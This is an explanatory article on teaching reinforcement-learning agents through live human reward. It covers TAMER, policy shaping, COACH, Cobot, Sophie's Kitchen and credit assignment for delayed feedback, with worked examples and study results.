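# Teaching agents by live reward and punishment: TAMER, policy shaping, COACH and the turn to comparisons

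## How a person can reward an agent in real time

Learning from human reward is a branch of machine learning in which a person, the trainer, teaches a program or robot, the agent, by watching it act and sending approval or disapproval as it goes. The trainer gives this feedback with a key press, a mouse click or a spoken "good", without writing code or performing the task. Researchers built a series of such systems between about 2001 and 2018. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, list applications to Tetris, a simulated cooking task, physical robots and a text-based online world. Later work on human feedback largely moved to asking a person which of two pieces of behaviour is better.

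This approach is appealing because judging is often easier than doing. Few people can fly a helicopter, even in simulation, and nobody can use a joystick to steer a robot that has more joints than the joystick has axes. Knox and Stone (2009) pointed out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that a person who could never demonstrate such a task may still be able to tell whether it is going well. This kind of judgement is called evaluative feedback. It only grades what the agent did, whereas a demonstration or an instruction shows or tells the agent what to do.

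### A robot in a corridor

Most of these systems use methods from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. For example, imagine a robot in a corridor three squares long, with a wall at the left end and a charging dock just past the right end. The robot's state is the square it stands on. It has two actions, left and right, and going left from the leftmost square only bumps it against the wall. A programmer has set the reward at 10 for the move that reaches the dock, which ends the run, and 0 for any other move. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always go right" or "toss a coin".

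Reward that arrives later usually counts for less. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks each reward once for every step of delay, so that the total the agent tries to maximise, its return, is

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a robot that starts in the middle square and goes right twice earns a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it first steps left and then comes back, the 10 arrives two steps later and the return drops to 7.29. At γ = 1, both routes return 10. At γ = 0, only the reward for the next move counts, and both moves from the middle square give zero, so the robot has no reason to prefer either.

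Two functions record how good things are under a given policy. V(s) is the average return from state s onward. Q(s, a) is the average return if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows its policy after that. The difference between them is the advantage, A = Q − V, which Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, explain as how much better or worse than expected the chosen action does. For the middle square, with γ at 0.9:

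| Policy | V | Q(left) | Q(right) | A(left) | A(right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 5.24 | 3.86 | 6.62 | −1.38 | +1.38 |
| Always go right | 9.00 | 7.29 | 9.00 | −1.71 | 0 |

Both rows show the advantage of going right, which depends on how the robot currently behaves. The advantage is 1.38 for a robot that wanders at random and zero for one that already goes right every time, because the move is then no improvement.

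### Pressing a key, choosing a clip

A trainer with two keys, plus and minus, now replaces the programmed reward. The robot starts in the middle square and takes one step per second, moving left once and then right three times to reach the dock. The trainer presses minus at 1.4 seconds, plus at 3.3 and plus at 4.2. The agent receives three numbers, −1, +1 and +1, each with its time.

This is scalar feedback, a judgement of a single piece of behaviour given as one number or one positive or negative mark. The stream of these values over a session is human reward. Each value rates a behaviour as good or bad on its own and indicates roughly when it happened, but not the reason for the rating, what the robot should have done instead, or which step the trainer meant. The minus at 1.4 seconds was surely about the first step, but by then the robot had turned round and was heading the right way. A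 program that applied every press to the step under way would punish the robot for correcting itself. Working out which past action a delayed signal was about is the problem of credit assignment, and it arises whenever steps come quickly because people take time to react.

Silence is even harder to interpret. The trainer pressed nothing between 1.4 and 3.3 seconds, perhaps out of indifference or while waiting to see what happened. Knox and Stone's 2009 system skips learning when no signal arrives, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may have been satisfied and left.

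A person can also judge the same four seconds by comparison. They watch two recorded clips, the one above and another in which the robot goes right twice and then sits in the dock, and pick the second. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) surveys deep-learning versions of this method, in which the clips last one or two seconds and the person sees both at once. An algorithm then fits a reward function to many such choices. Reaction time no longer matters, because both clips are over before the person answers, and a missing answer can't be mistaken for a judgment. But the choice gives only an order. It doesn't show whether the person thought both clips were dreadful or both were fine, how large the difference was, or that the wasted first step caused it.

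### Three readings of a plus

Suppose the trainer presses plus as the robot steps right from the middle square, and the program matches the press to the correct step. The program must still interpret the press. Zhang and colleagues count this among the main challenges of the field because the interpretation determines how the policy changes. Designers have interpreted such feedback in three ways.

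The oldest approach treats the trainer's plus as a reward of the same kind as the 10 points at the dock. The agent adds up these rewards and looks for the policy that brings in the most. The attraction is that all the standard algorithms apply unchanged, but they are designed for rewards that stay the same for the same move throughout learning. TAMER, Knox and Stone's 2009 framework, is a cautious version of this approach. It learns to predict the trainer's reward and picks the action with the highest prediction at that moment, which in effect sets γ to 0.

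Policy shaping treats the plus as a label indicating that moving right was the correct action in this square. A twentieth plus for the same move slightly raises the program's confidence that the move is correct, but does not add to a total reward. The program treats one minus among twenty pluses as a probable mistake by the person.

The COACH algorithm, in 2017, adopted another interpretation, in which the trainer is commenting on improvement. Positive feedback means "better than you have been doing", so it represents the advantage rather than the reward. In the corridor, this trainer rewards the coin-tossing robot for stepping right, because the step is worth 1.38 more than its usual behaviour, but gives the competent robot nothing for the same step. The trainer stops giving feedback because the robot's usual behaviour has become as good as the step, not because the step has lost value.

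The correct reading depends on how people give rewards, and they may not all do it in the same way. Zhang and colleagues note that the nature of the feedback can vary with the task, the trainer and the instructions the trainer receives.

### Clickers and robot dogs

Teaching by small, well-timed signals comes from animal training. Dorey and Cox (2018), in *Function matters*, trace its popular form to a 1951 article in *Scientific American* by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Food is a good reward but slow to deliver, so Skinner proposed that the trainer make a sound at the moment of the desired behaviour and follow it with food. After enough pairings, the sound itself should work as a reward. Trainers later settled on a small plastic clicker. They click for rough approximations of the behaviour they want, then raise the standard step by step, a procedure called shaping. In 1952 a journalist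 challenged Skinner to teach a Dalmatian to run up a wall. Skinner used a camera flash as the signal, and the dog was jumping up the wall in 20 minutes.

Clicker training is popular, but how the click affects the animal is not fully clear. Different trainers have held that it marks the behaviour, bridges the gap until the food arrives, or acts as a reward in its own right. Dorey and Cox found that in four of five controlled studies, adding a click or similar signal to food did not speed up learning. In the fifth, dwarf goats learned faster with the signal, but they also heard a separate tone after mistakes, which may explain the difference. However, these studies mostly delivered the food straight after the behaviour, so there was little of the delay that the click is meant to bridge.

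Kaplan and Oudeyer describe clicker training for AIBO, Sony's robot dog, in the patent *Training of autonomous robots* (2004). They had first tried waiting for the robot to sit down of its own accord so that the trainer could name the behaviour, but this took too long when the robot had many behaviours to choose from. In clicker training, the trainer says "good" to make the robot try behaviours similar to the one it has just performed. "Bravo" or a pat on the head ends the search, and the robot stores the behaviour with whatever command word the trainer then gives.

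The AIBO method used two signals for what later systems had to convey with a single positive reward. "Good" means the robot is getting closer to the desired behaviour, and "Bravo" means the finished behaviour is correct. Knox and Stone pointed out in 2009 that the published work on robot-dog clicker training measured no explicit level of performance, so it is hard to know how well the method worked.

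### Cobot and its many trainers

The first large body of data on how people reward a learning agent came from LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world founded in 1990. Its users move between rooms, talk, and act on one another by typing verbs. Cobot, a software agent, had been running there since September 1999, mostly in the Living Room, where it answered questions about who interacted with whom. From 10 May to 10 October 2000, its designers let it act unprompted and learn from users' reactions. *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) first described the experiment, and *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) described it more fully.

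Every few minutes Cobot chose among nine actions. It could stay silent, raise a topic in one of four ways, start one of two kinds of "roll call" (a local word game in which users chime in to agree with a phrase), comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users to each other. Anyone present could type "reward" or "punish". Cobot also counted verbs that users aimed at one another, such as "hug" and "spank", as weaker rewards and punishments. It applied all feedback that arrived before its next action to the last one. This rule was crude because Cobot also answered questions, and some users were rewarding it for the answers instead.

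Cobot's designers had it learn a separate policy for each user and blend the policies of whoever was in the room. They expected users' tastes to differ, and they didn't want the few enthusiasts they expected to do most of the training to govern everyone's conversation. Over five months Cobot took 63,123 actions, and only 3,171 of them, about one in twenty, drew any reward or punishment. As the designers had expected, a few enthusiasts did most of the training. Of the 254 users who gave feedback, 218 gave it 20 times or fewer, while one, "User M", gave it 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total.

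Cobot learned almost nothing for most users, and its policy for them stayed close to random, but it learned a good deal for committed users. User M liked roll calls, and the policy for User M came to choose them with probability 0.99. When User M entered the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards roll calls. User S preferred remarks on the social scene, and the probability of choosing them rose to 0.38 from a chance level of 0.11.

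Yet average reward, which usually rises when reinforcement learning succeeds, fell. The total amount of feedback, ignoring whether it was positive or negative, also fell, because people were giving less of both rather than simply replacing praise with punishment.

Isbell and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that users' tastes change. LambdaMOO's users prized novelty, and a joke they loved at first could annoy them a few months later. What Cobot learned about "User O" hints at this, since that user seemed to dislike roll calls most when there had just been several. The second is that satisfied users stop giving feedback. Once Cobot behaved as they wished, they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish the occasional mistake. The evidence for this is that Users M and S both gave less feedback as the experiment went on, even though Cobot had learned what they liked.

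That evidence is suggestive, but User M may have been happy with the roll calls or may have grown tired of typing "reward", and nobody measured satisfaction independently. The difference hardly matters for deciding how to interpret human reward. In either case, the reward for an action shrank while the trainer's opinion of it may not have changed, and an agent that treats human reward as income cannot distinguish this from disapproval.

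### Two keys and a simulated arm

The same difficulty arose a decade later with powered prosthetic arms. In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues wanted amputees to be able to adjust their arms without a clinician. Such arms take their commands from electrical activity in the wearer's muscles, and the mapping from muscle signal to movement needs repeated calibration. The team recorded muscle signals from one able-bodied subject and fed them to a simulated arm with a moving elbow and wrist. A trainer saw the arm's position with the target position laid over it, and pressed one key for a reward of +0.5 or another for −0.5. No press counted as 0.

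The controller updated itself every 5 milliseconds, far faster than anyone can react, so the program kept each press as a trace that faded over a short time. With less than ten minutes of the trainer's attention, the arm learned to follow its targets most of the time, including on a second recording that it had not trained on. The team attributed its consistent errors largely to the trainer, who had judged by eye what was close enough. The study had one subject and no physical arm, so it showed little more than that the method could work.

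The discount factor was 0.99 per step. Because each step lasted 5 milliseconds, a reward one second away counted for about 0.13 of its value, as Knox and Stone calculated in 2014. Cobot had used a discount factor of 0.7. Knox and Stone found that all the earlier systems, these two included, discounted future reward more steeply than is usual when a program supplies the reward.

Pilarski and colleagues also saw a problem with counting a trainer's silence as zero reward. When expected reward stops coming, the gap between prediction and outcome widens, and their algorithm varies its movements more. This helps if the user's wishes have changed, but it can spoil a good policy if the user stopped pressing keys only because the arm works. The team noted that one could freeze learning once training was over, but thought it much better to find a way to keep the reward steady while the person did less.

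## Sophie's Kitchen: how untrained people use a reward signal

The programs behind Cobot and the simulated arm treated each human reward as a judgement of something the agent had just done. In 2006 Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested whether people use reward that way. They built a video game, Sophie's Kitchen, in which a player trains a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake, and logged every reward the player sent.

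### Teaching a robot to bake

Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. Flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray start on the shelf. Sophie can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object, and can hold only one object at a time. Sophie has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, put the batter in the tray and put the tray in the oven. *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis on the project (Thomaz, 2006), lists one working sequence of 28 actions. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, are disasters that bring an automatic reward of −1, end the trial and reset the kitchen. Every state short of the goal also carries a penalty of 0.04, to encourage short sequences.

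Sophie learns by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table with one estimate for each pair of state and action. After every action the program updates the estimate for the pair it has just tried:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the state Sophie has landed in, and the "max" term is the highest estimate for any action available there. The learning rate α, which was 0.3 in this game, sets how far the estimate moves each time. The discount factor γ was 0.75. Suppose every estimate is zero, and the player sends +1 when Sophie picks up the bowl. Ignoring the small penalty, the estimate for that move rises to 0.3, and a second +1 raises it to 0.51. Sophie chooses at random among the actions with the highest estimates.

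A discount factor of 0.75 is low for a task of 28 actions. At the first action, the reward for a finished cake is discounted to about 0.0004 of its value, so a player has good reason to reward the early steps directly.

To send a reward, the player holds down the mouse button and drags. Dragging up makes a green box for a positive reward, and dragging down makes a red box for a negative one. The size of the box sets the reward's value, between −1 and 1, and releasing the button sends it. Sophie keeps moving while the player does this. If two rewards arrive during one action, the program uses only the later one.

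The player could also attach the reward to an object by starting the drag on it. The instructions compared this to saying "Hey Sophie, this is what I'm talking about". But the learning algorithm ignored the object and treated the reward like any other. The researchers had added the option only to find out what people were trying to communicate.

Eighteen people played for about half an hour each. They were told that they could only give Sophie feedback, not tell her what to do. They stopped when they thought Sophie was ready, and the experimenter then tested the robot and paid them between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake it could make alone. Seventeen of the 18 taught Sophie the task. "Untrained" here means that nobody had coached the players in how to teach Sophie. Some of them knew machine learning well, and on a scale from 1 to 7 the players rated their experience with it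 at 3.7 on average, with a wide spread. A software error interrupted four sessions, so some analyses cover only 13 people.

### Rewarding the next move

Eight of the 18 players gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had just used. If they had been using these rewards as feedback, most would have gone to that object. In interviews afterwards, many players said they had been pointing out the object they wanted Sophie to use next.

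Thomaz and colleagues looked for a reward that could not be praise for something Sophie had already done, and chose rewards given to the empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie was facing it. Both objects have to leave the shelf, and no useful sequence puts them back there empty, so a positive reward to either one makes sense only as advice to pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 players gave such a reward at least once, and well over half did so often. Thomaz and Breazeal explain in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, an early article that shares its title with the thesis, that the other objects were less suitable because some players had Sophie put things away after use. A reward to the flour on the shelf, for example, might have been praise for tidying up.

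Q-learning cannot use this advice. Suppose Sophie has just turned from the table to the shelf and the player sends +1 to the bowl. The program raises its estimate for turning to the shelf but does not change its estimate for picking up the bowl. This does little harm if turning was the right move. But if Sophie has just made the mistake of putting the empty bowl back on the shelf, a player who sends +1 to mean "pick that up again" rewards her for putting it back.

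Thomaz and colleagues stress that people did this even though the instructions described the messages as feedback. The interface makes this less surprising. Telling Sophie "what I'm talking about" could refer to the last action or the next one, and clicking on a bowl is a natural way to ask for it. The evidence also comes entirely from object rewards, because researchers have nothing to check when a reward has no object attached. The experiment shows that people who can point at things while rewarding will use the pointing to give directions, but it can't show how much direction people put into a bare plus or minus key, such as those used to train the simulated arm.

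### More praise than punishment

On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Most players gave more positive rewards than negative ones even in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so they were not just responding to her progress, as the researchers first thought. Later work calls this tendency positive bias. It is a problem for designers because an agent built to collect as much reward as possible may learn to keep earning praise instead of finishing the task.

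Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players favored reward over punishment because they saw Sophie as a social being that needed encouragement, and perhaps felt bad about punishing it. Players may also have thought that praise teaches better. This explanation has the most direct support because a number of players gave it in their interviews, though people's accounts of their own motives are not always reliable.

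Another possibility is that punishment seemed not to work. A Q-learning agent does not visibly react to praise or punishment. The changed estimate affects its choices only when it returns to the same state, which can take a long time. An agent that carries on as before seems to have understood if it was praised but seems defiant if it was punished, so a player may conclude that punishment is a waste of effort. If this explanation is right, the bias should grow during a session as players lose faith in punishment. Finding it in the first quarter counts only slightly against the idea, because a quarter of a half-hour session is several minutes, which gives a player plenty of time to notice.

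Two features of the game may have raised the figure. First, the program itself punished disasters, so players had less need to punish the worst mistakes. It also rewarded finished cakes, but early in training those are much rarer than disasters. Second, players gave their advice about bowls and trays as positive reward. A player who wants Sophie to pick up one of five objects will more naturally send one green message than four red ones, so some of the apparent praise was probably guidance.

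The study could not separate these causes. Its 18 players all did the same task with the same interface. The 69.8% figure is good evidence that these players favoured praise before Sophie had earned it, but another task, or a robot that flinched at a red box, might have produced a different number.

### Trainers who adjust to the learner

Players in Sophie's Kitchen sent an average of 0.77 rewards per action over the whole session, and the rate rose through the first three quarters. By the third quarter, many players were sending about one reward per action, and some were sending more. Thomaz and colleagues had expected feedback to decline, as it had over months among Cobot's users, though on a smaller scale.

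In interviews, players said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping, even though Sophie did not react to it straight away. Many described Sophie as learning in stages, with large, sudden improvements. Although they knew nothing about the algorithm, this is a fair description of a Q-learning agent, which acts more or less at random during a trial and shows what it has learned only after a restart. But Q-learning gains more from rewards early in training than from later ones, so the players were increasing their rewards at the wrong time.

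Many people tried the object rewards at first but then gave them up, and several said the rewards did not seem to be working. They were right, because the program ignored the object.

Neither pattern contradicts the decline that Cobot's designers saw. People in a paid half-hour session with a score at the end have good reason to keep going, while Cobot's users had only their own amusement. The reported rise also covers only the first three quarters of each session, when Sophie still had much to learn. We can infer little from it about what trainers do once an agent behaves well, which is when one would expect them to ease off.

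### A separate channel for guidance

Since players had been using one signal for two purposes, Thomaz gave them two signals. The new version dropped object rewards. The left mouse button still sent positive and negative feedback, and the right button now drew a yellow square round an object, which the instructions described as a way to direct Sophie's attention to it. The program used the two messages at different points in each cycle:

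1. Sophie pauses for 1.5 seconds before acting. If the player marks an object in that time, the program stores it.
2. If there is a stored object, Sophie chooses at random among the available actions that involve it. If there is none, Sophie chooses in the usual way, from the estimates in the table.
3. Sophie carries out the action, and a short delay gives the player time to judge it.
4. The program takes any reward the player sends and updates the estimate for that action with the ordinary Q-learning rule.

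Guidance therefore changes which action Sophie tries next, while reward changes the value Sophie assigns to an action already tried. At the start of a trial, Sophie faces the shelf with empty hands and can take seven actions, turning in either of two directions or picking up one of five objects. A yellow square around the bowl leaves only picking up the bowl, so guidance at that point is almost an instruction.

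Thomaz first measured how much this could help in skilled hands, by training ten agents with guidance and ten without on a simplified version of the task. With guidance, the agents needed 39% fewer actions. The more important test used ordinary players. Eleven new recruits had the guidance channel, and Thomaz compared them with 17 players who could send only feedback:

| Average per player | Feedback only | Feedback and guidance |
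|---|---|---|
| Trials | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions | 816 | 368 |
| Trials ending in failure | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 |

Guided agents finished training with less than half as many actions as unguided agents, and they visited about half as many different states. They also spent 72.4% of their time in what Thomaz defined as the "good" region, the states on reasonably short routes to a finished cake, compared with 60.3% for unguided agents.

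The drop in failures is harder to interpret. About 66% of trials failed without guidance and about 81% failed with it, so the average guided trial was no safer. Guided players had fewer failures in total because they needed far fewer trials. They finished after about three trials that did not fail, compared with nearly ten for unguided players. Players also chose when to stop training Sophie, and those who could direct the robot may have become confident sooner. The number of failures before the first finished cake does not depend on that choice, and it fell by 41%, which suggests that the gain was real. Guidance may not explain all of it, because the guided version also paused before every action, and players may have used that time to think about their feedback.

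Thomaz then tested an online version of the game in which Sophie turned to look for one second at each object it was considering before it chose. It looked at one object when it was confident and several when it was uncertain. Players who saw this behaviour timed their guidance better than players who did not. They sent 48% of it when Sophie had three or more equally good options, compared with 36% in the other group, and 79% when Sophie had three or fewer, compared with 85%. (The categories overlap at three, so the figures add up to more than 100%.) People adjust their teaching to what they can see of the learner, as the first 18 players had done without any help, though the effect here was modest.

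### Undoing a punished action

The other redesign dealt with punishment. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal argue in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* that praise means the agent did the right thing, while punishment means both that its last action was wrong and that it is now in a bad position and should do something about it. Ordinary Q-learning acts only on the judgment of the last action.

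Suppose Sophie picks up the eggs and turns to face the oven. The player expects Sophie to put them in and sends a red box. Q-learning lowers its estimate of the value of turning to the oven with the eggs in hand. That will help the next time Sophie is in the same state, but Sophie is still facing the oven with the eggs and may well put them in.

In the new version, a reward below −0.25 lowered the estimate as before and also made Sophie reverse its last action if it could. Sophie undid a left turn by turning right, and put down whatever it had just picked up. It could not undo using one object on another, such as mixing eggs into batter. In the example, Sophie would turn away from the oven, still holding the eggs.

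Thomaz tested this online with 97 players, randomly assigned to one version or the other. The task left out the bowl and spoon, so Sophie only had to put the eggs and flour in the tray and the tray in the oven. With the undo response, average failures fell from 6.94 to 4.37, and failures before the first success fell from 6.4 to 3.87. Sophie reached the first success after 165 actions instead of 209. Total actions fell by 12%, from 256 to 224, but players varied so much that this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.095 on a one-tailed test).

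This is firmer evidence than the guidance test provides, because the groups were larger and formed at random. It supports the undo response as a design more strongly than it supports the theory that players meant "go back" when they sent a red box. In a kitchen where one wrong move ends the trial, stepping back after a warning would probably reduce failures whatever players meant. The researchers had also hoped that a visible reaction would make people more willing to punish and so even out the balance of praise and punishment. Thomaz's results for the undo test measure how well Sophie learned, so they don't show whether this happened.

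The undo response needs no extra buttons, but it works only after the agent has made a mistake. The guidance channel acts earlier, but the player has to say what should happen next. A later paper, *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, describes a method between the two, in which the agent shows what it intends to do and the trainer judges that intention. The paper compares this to a stalking cat, which freezes low to the ground before it pounces and so warns an observer of the attack. It starts from TAMER, whose trainers had one button for positive feedback and one for negative, and adds a second pair for feedback on intended actions. A trainer can then object to a move before the agent makes it, without the program treating the objection as feedback on the previous move.

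## TAMER: learning to predict the trainer's reward

Sophie's program added the player's rewards to the game's and learned which actions led to the largest total. *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement; Knox and Stone, 2008) used the same kind of signal to fit a model of the trainer. Its agent takes the action for which the model predicts the highest reward.

The task supplies no reward, so an action is correct if the trainer approves of it. Two people can therefore train the same agent to do opposite things. *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) describes training the robot Nexi both to follow its trainer and to keep away.

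### A model of the trainer

Knox and Stone suppose that the trainer has in mind a function, H(s, a), which gives the reward they would send for action a in state s. The agent builds an estimate of this function, Ĥ(s, a). Each response from the trainer gives the agent one labelled example, with the state and action as the input and the trainer's reward as the label. Fitting a function to labelled examples is supervised learning, which is usually much easier than learning from rewards that arrive long after the actions that earned them.

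The estimate does not have to match the trainer's numbers. It is enough that, for any two actions available in a state,

Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) exactly when H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂)

because the agent uses the predictions only to pick the best action. A trainer who sends +4 for every good move and one who sends +1 can therefore end up with the same policy.

The model needs to include the action. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) found in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* that an agent that modelled reward by state alone showed no appreciable learning. To teach such an agent, a trainer would have to rank all the states correctly, but if the model includes actions, the trainer only has to make the best action in each state rank highest.

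TAMER ignores future reward on the assumption that the trainer's feedback already accounts for an action's long-term effects. In draughts, a programmed reward typically stays at zero until the game ends, and the learner must then work out which of its many moves deserved the credit. A human trainer gives feedback sooner. Knox, Fasel and Stone point out that a trainer who sees that a move will lead to trouble may punish it even if it loses no pieces.

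In the corridor example, a plus for stepping right from the middle square is therefore closer to Q(s, a) than to the programmed reward of 0 for that step. Knox, Glass and colleagues draw a similar comparison in *How humans teach agents* (2012), but they describe human reward as a noisy sample of the return the trainer expects. The trainer may misunderstand the task or misjudge what the agent will do next.

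The argument also assumes that the trainer judges the steps along the way. A trainer who rewards the robot only when it reaches the dock teaches TAMER nothing about how to get there. Knox, Stone and Breazeal accept this limitation, writing that the trainer "must micromanage the agent's behavior". Later versions of TAMER do plan ahead, but this causes other problems.

Knox and Stone expected the trainer's function to change over time. Knox, Fasel and Stone conjectured that people raise their standards for an agent as animal trainers do, and so reward improvement rather than absolute quality. They had not tested this, and their main evidence was the fall in feedback to Cobot. They recommended a learning method that updates after each signal and gives recent signals more weight, so that the model can follow the trainer's rising standards. This helps with gradual change, but a function of state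 and action cannot represent how well the agent has been doing lately.

### One pass through the algorithm

Knox and Stone used a linear model. The program describes each possible action by a list of numbers, its features f, and predicts the reward as a weighted sum of them, w · f. In Tetris, for example, the features describe how placing a piece would change the board. All the weights start at zero, and the program then repeats this loop once per time step:

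1. Add up the trainer's key presses since the last step to get h.
2. If h is zero, go straight to step 4.
3. Subtract the predicted reward for the last action from h to get the error, then adjust the weights: w ← w + α × error × f.
4. Observe the current state.
5. Compute the features of every available action and predict the reward for each.
6. Take the action with the highest prediction, store its features as f, and wait for the next time step.

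The step size α sets how far one signal moves the weights. Suppose α is 0.1 and the agent has two features, the number of holes a piece leaves beneath it and the number of rows it adds to the stack's height. The first piece leaves two holes and adds one row, and the trainer presses minus once. The prediction was 0, so the error is −1. The weight for holes becomes −0.2 and the weight for height becomes −0.1.

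The agent can place the next piece in one of two spots. The first would leave one hole and add no height, for a predicted reward of −0.2. The second would leave no holes and add one row, for a predicted reward of −0.1, so the agent picks the second. A single key press has changed its choice on a board it has never seen. Sophie's table of estimates could not generalise like this.

The same example shows why the program skips the update when the trainer is silent. Suppose the trainer says nothing about the second piece and the program counts this as a reward of 0. The error would be 0 − (−0.1) = 0.1, and the weight for height would move back to −0.09. A long silence would gradually erase what the trainer had taught. Skipping the update leaves the policy unchanged when the trainer leaves, which avoids the problem Pilarski and colleagues saw in their simulated arm. But the agent also learns nothing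 when a trainer deliberately withholds praise. Not every version of TAMER has this rule. Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015), in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, note that their agent suspends learning during silence, unlike the one in Knox's 2012 dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*.

Step 6 always picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Most trial-and-error learners sometimes pick another action at random, in case it is better than predicted. Knox and Stone found that TAMER agents didn't need to do this on many tasks, because the trainer makes them explore. Each time the trainer punishes an action, its predicted reward falls, and the agent switches when another action's prediction is higher. This fails if there is a good action that the trainer doesn't know about or can't judge.

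It may also work badly with trainers who prefer praise to punishment, as Sophie's players did. An agent praised for a mediocre action will keep choosing it until the trainer punishes it. One strategy that Knox and Stone suggested to their Tetris trainers helps with this. If the agent was not doing what they wanted, trainers could punish more and reward less until the desired move appeared, and then reward it heavily.

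TAMER uses few new techniques. On a website that accompanies the 2009 paper, Knox and Stone explain how to convert Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning method closely related to Q-learning, into TAMER. The main changes are to set the discount factor to 0, always choose the action with the highest estimated value, replace the programmed reward with the trainer's signal, and skip the update when that signal is zero.

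### Spreading a reward over recent steps

In Tetris, the program has a simple way to match rewards to actions. It counts any key the trainer presses while one piece is falling towards the placement of the previous piece. In the 2008 version, the agent could therefore repeat a bad move once before the first punishment took effect.

This rule breaks down when the agent takes several steps before the trainer can react. Knox and Stone's solution in 2009 was to estimate how likely each recent step was to be the one the trainer meant. They began with a probability density f(x) for the trainer's delay, where x is the number of seconds between the action and the key press. If a step began tᵢ seconds before the press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, its credit is

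cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ

This is the probability that the delay falls within that step, and the credits for all the steps add up to 1.

Knox and Stone based the shape of the density on a 1984 study by the psychologist William Hockley, who measured how long people take to search a display and press a button. The distribution of these times rises quickly to a peak and then tails off slowly, so a gamma distribution fits it well. Knox and Stone always gave zero probability to delays under 0.2 seconds, assuming that nobody responds that fast. In their experiment with a fast task, they used a simpler density that treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely.

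The steps in that task lasted about 0.15 seconds. If the trainer presses a key just as a step ends, the credits are:

| Step, counting back from the press | Seconds before the press | Part between 0.2 and 0.6 s | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent | 0 to 0.15 | 0 s | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Fourth | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

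Each credit is the time in the third column divided by 0.4, the total width of the window. The program multiplies each step's features by that step's credit, adds the results, and uses the total in place of f when it updates the weights.

Suppose the agent is a car that pushed left during the third and fourth steps and then switched to pushing right. With one feature for each direction, the combined features are 0.75 for left and 0.25 for right. If the weights start at zero, α is 0.1 and the trainer presses minus, the weight for left falls by 0.075 and the weight for right by 0.025. Most of the punishment goes to pushing left, even though the car was already pushing right when the trainer pressed the key.

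Some of the credit still goes to the wrong action, and the program relies on later signals to correct this. The method also assumes that each key press is about a single step, which Knox and Stone expected to be wrong at times. Reaction times differ between people, so Knox, Fasel and Stone suggested measuring each trainer's and adjusting the density to fit.

A more serious problem is that the density assigns credit only to past actions. Many of Sophie's players used rewards to say what Sophie should do next, and TAMER would apply such a reward to earlier actions. Knox, Fasel and Stone knew of this result and expected trainers to reward actions they could anticipate, but had no clear way to divide credit between past and future actions.

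### Nine people teach Tetris

Knox and Stone first tested TAMER on Tetris, in which pieces made of four squares fall onto a board 10 columns wide and 20 rows high. A completed row disappears, and the game ends when the stack reaches the top. As in other research on Tetris, the agent chose where each piece would land instead of steering it down. Knox and Stone represented the board with 22 features, including the height of each column, the differences in height between neighbouring columns, and the number of holes.

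Nine people trained agents using two keys, and could press a key several times to send a stronger signal. Five were well versed in AI and four had no background in computer science. By the third game their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that had learned without a trainer:

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
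|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | No learning before game 100 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | No learning before game 500 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | No learning before game 100 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The last two methods are forms of policy search, which tries out many complete sets of weights and keeps the ones that score best. They eventually played thousands of times better than TAMER, but only after at least a thousand times as many games. Knox and Stone's main claim was about learning speed, which they argued matters most when practice can do harm, for example by wearing out a robot or endangering someone.

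The speed advantage is real, but the table makes it look larger than it was. Knox and Stone took the other results from the literature, so the programs did not all run under the same conditions. Policy iteration started from hand-set weights that already cleared about 30 lines, so it did not need a hundred games to reach a modest level of play. One version of the relational learner cleared about 42 lines in its third game, which shows that a program without a trainer could come fairly close to TAMER's early score. Its developers rejected that version because its play had collapsed by the fifth game and never recovered.

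The results come from each trainer's third run, after two practice runs with other agents. Knox and Stone had also advised the trainers on strategy, and the AI researchers among them were competing for a prize, a choice of Russian vodka or a meal. Three games is a fair count of the training the agent needed, but it leaves out the time the trainers spent learning to teach.

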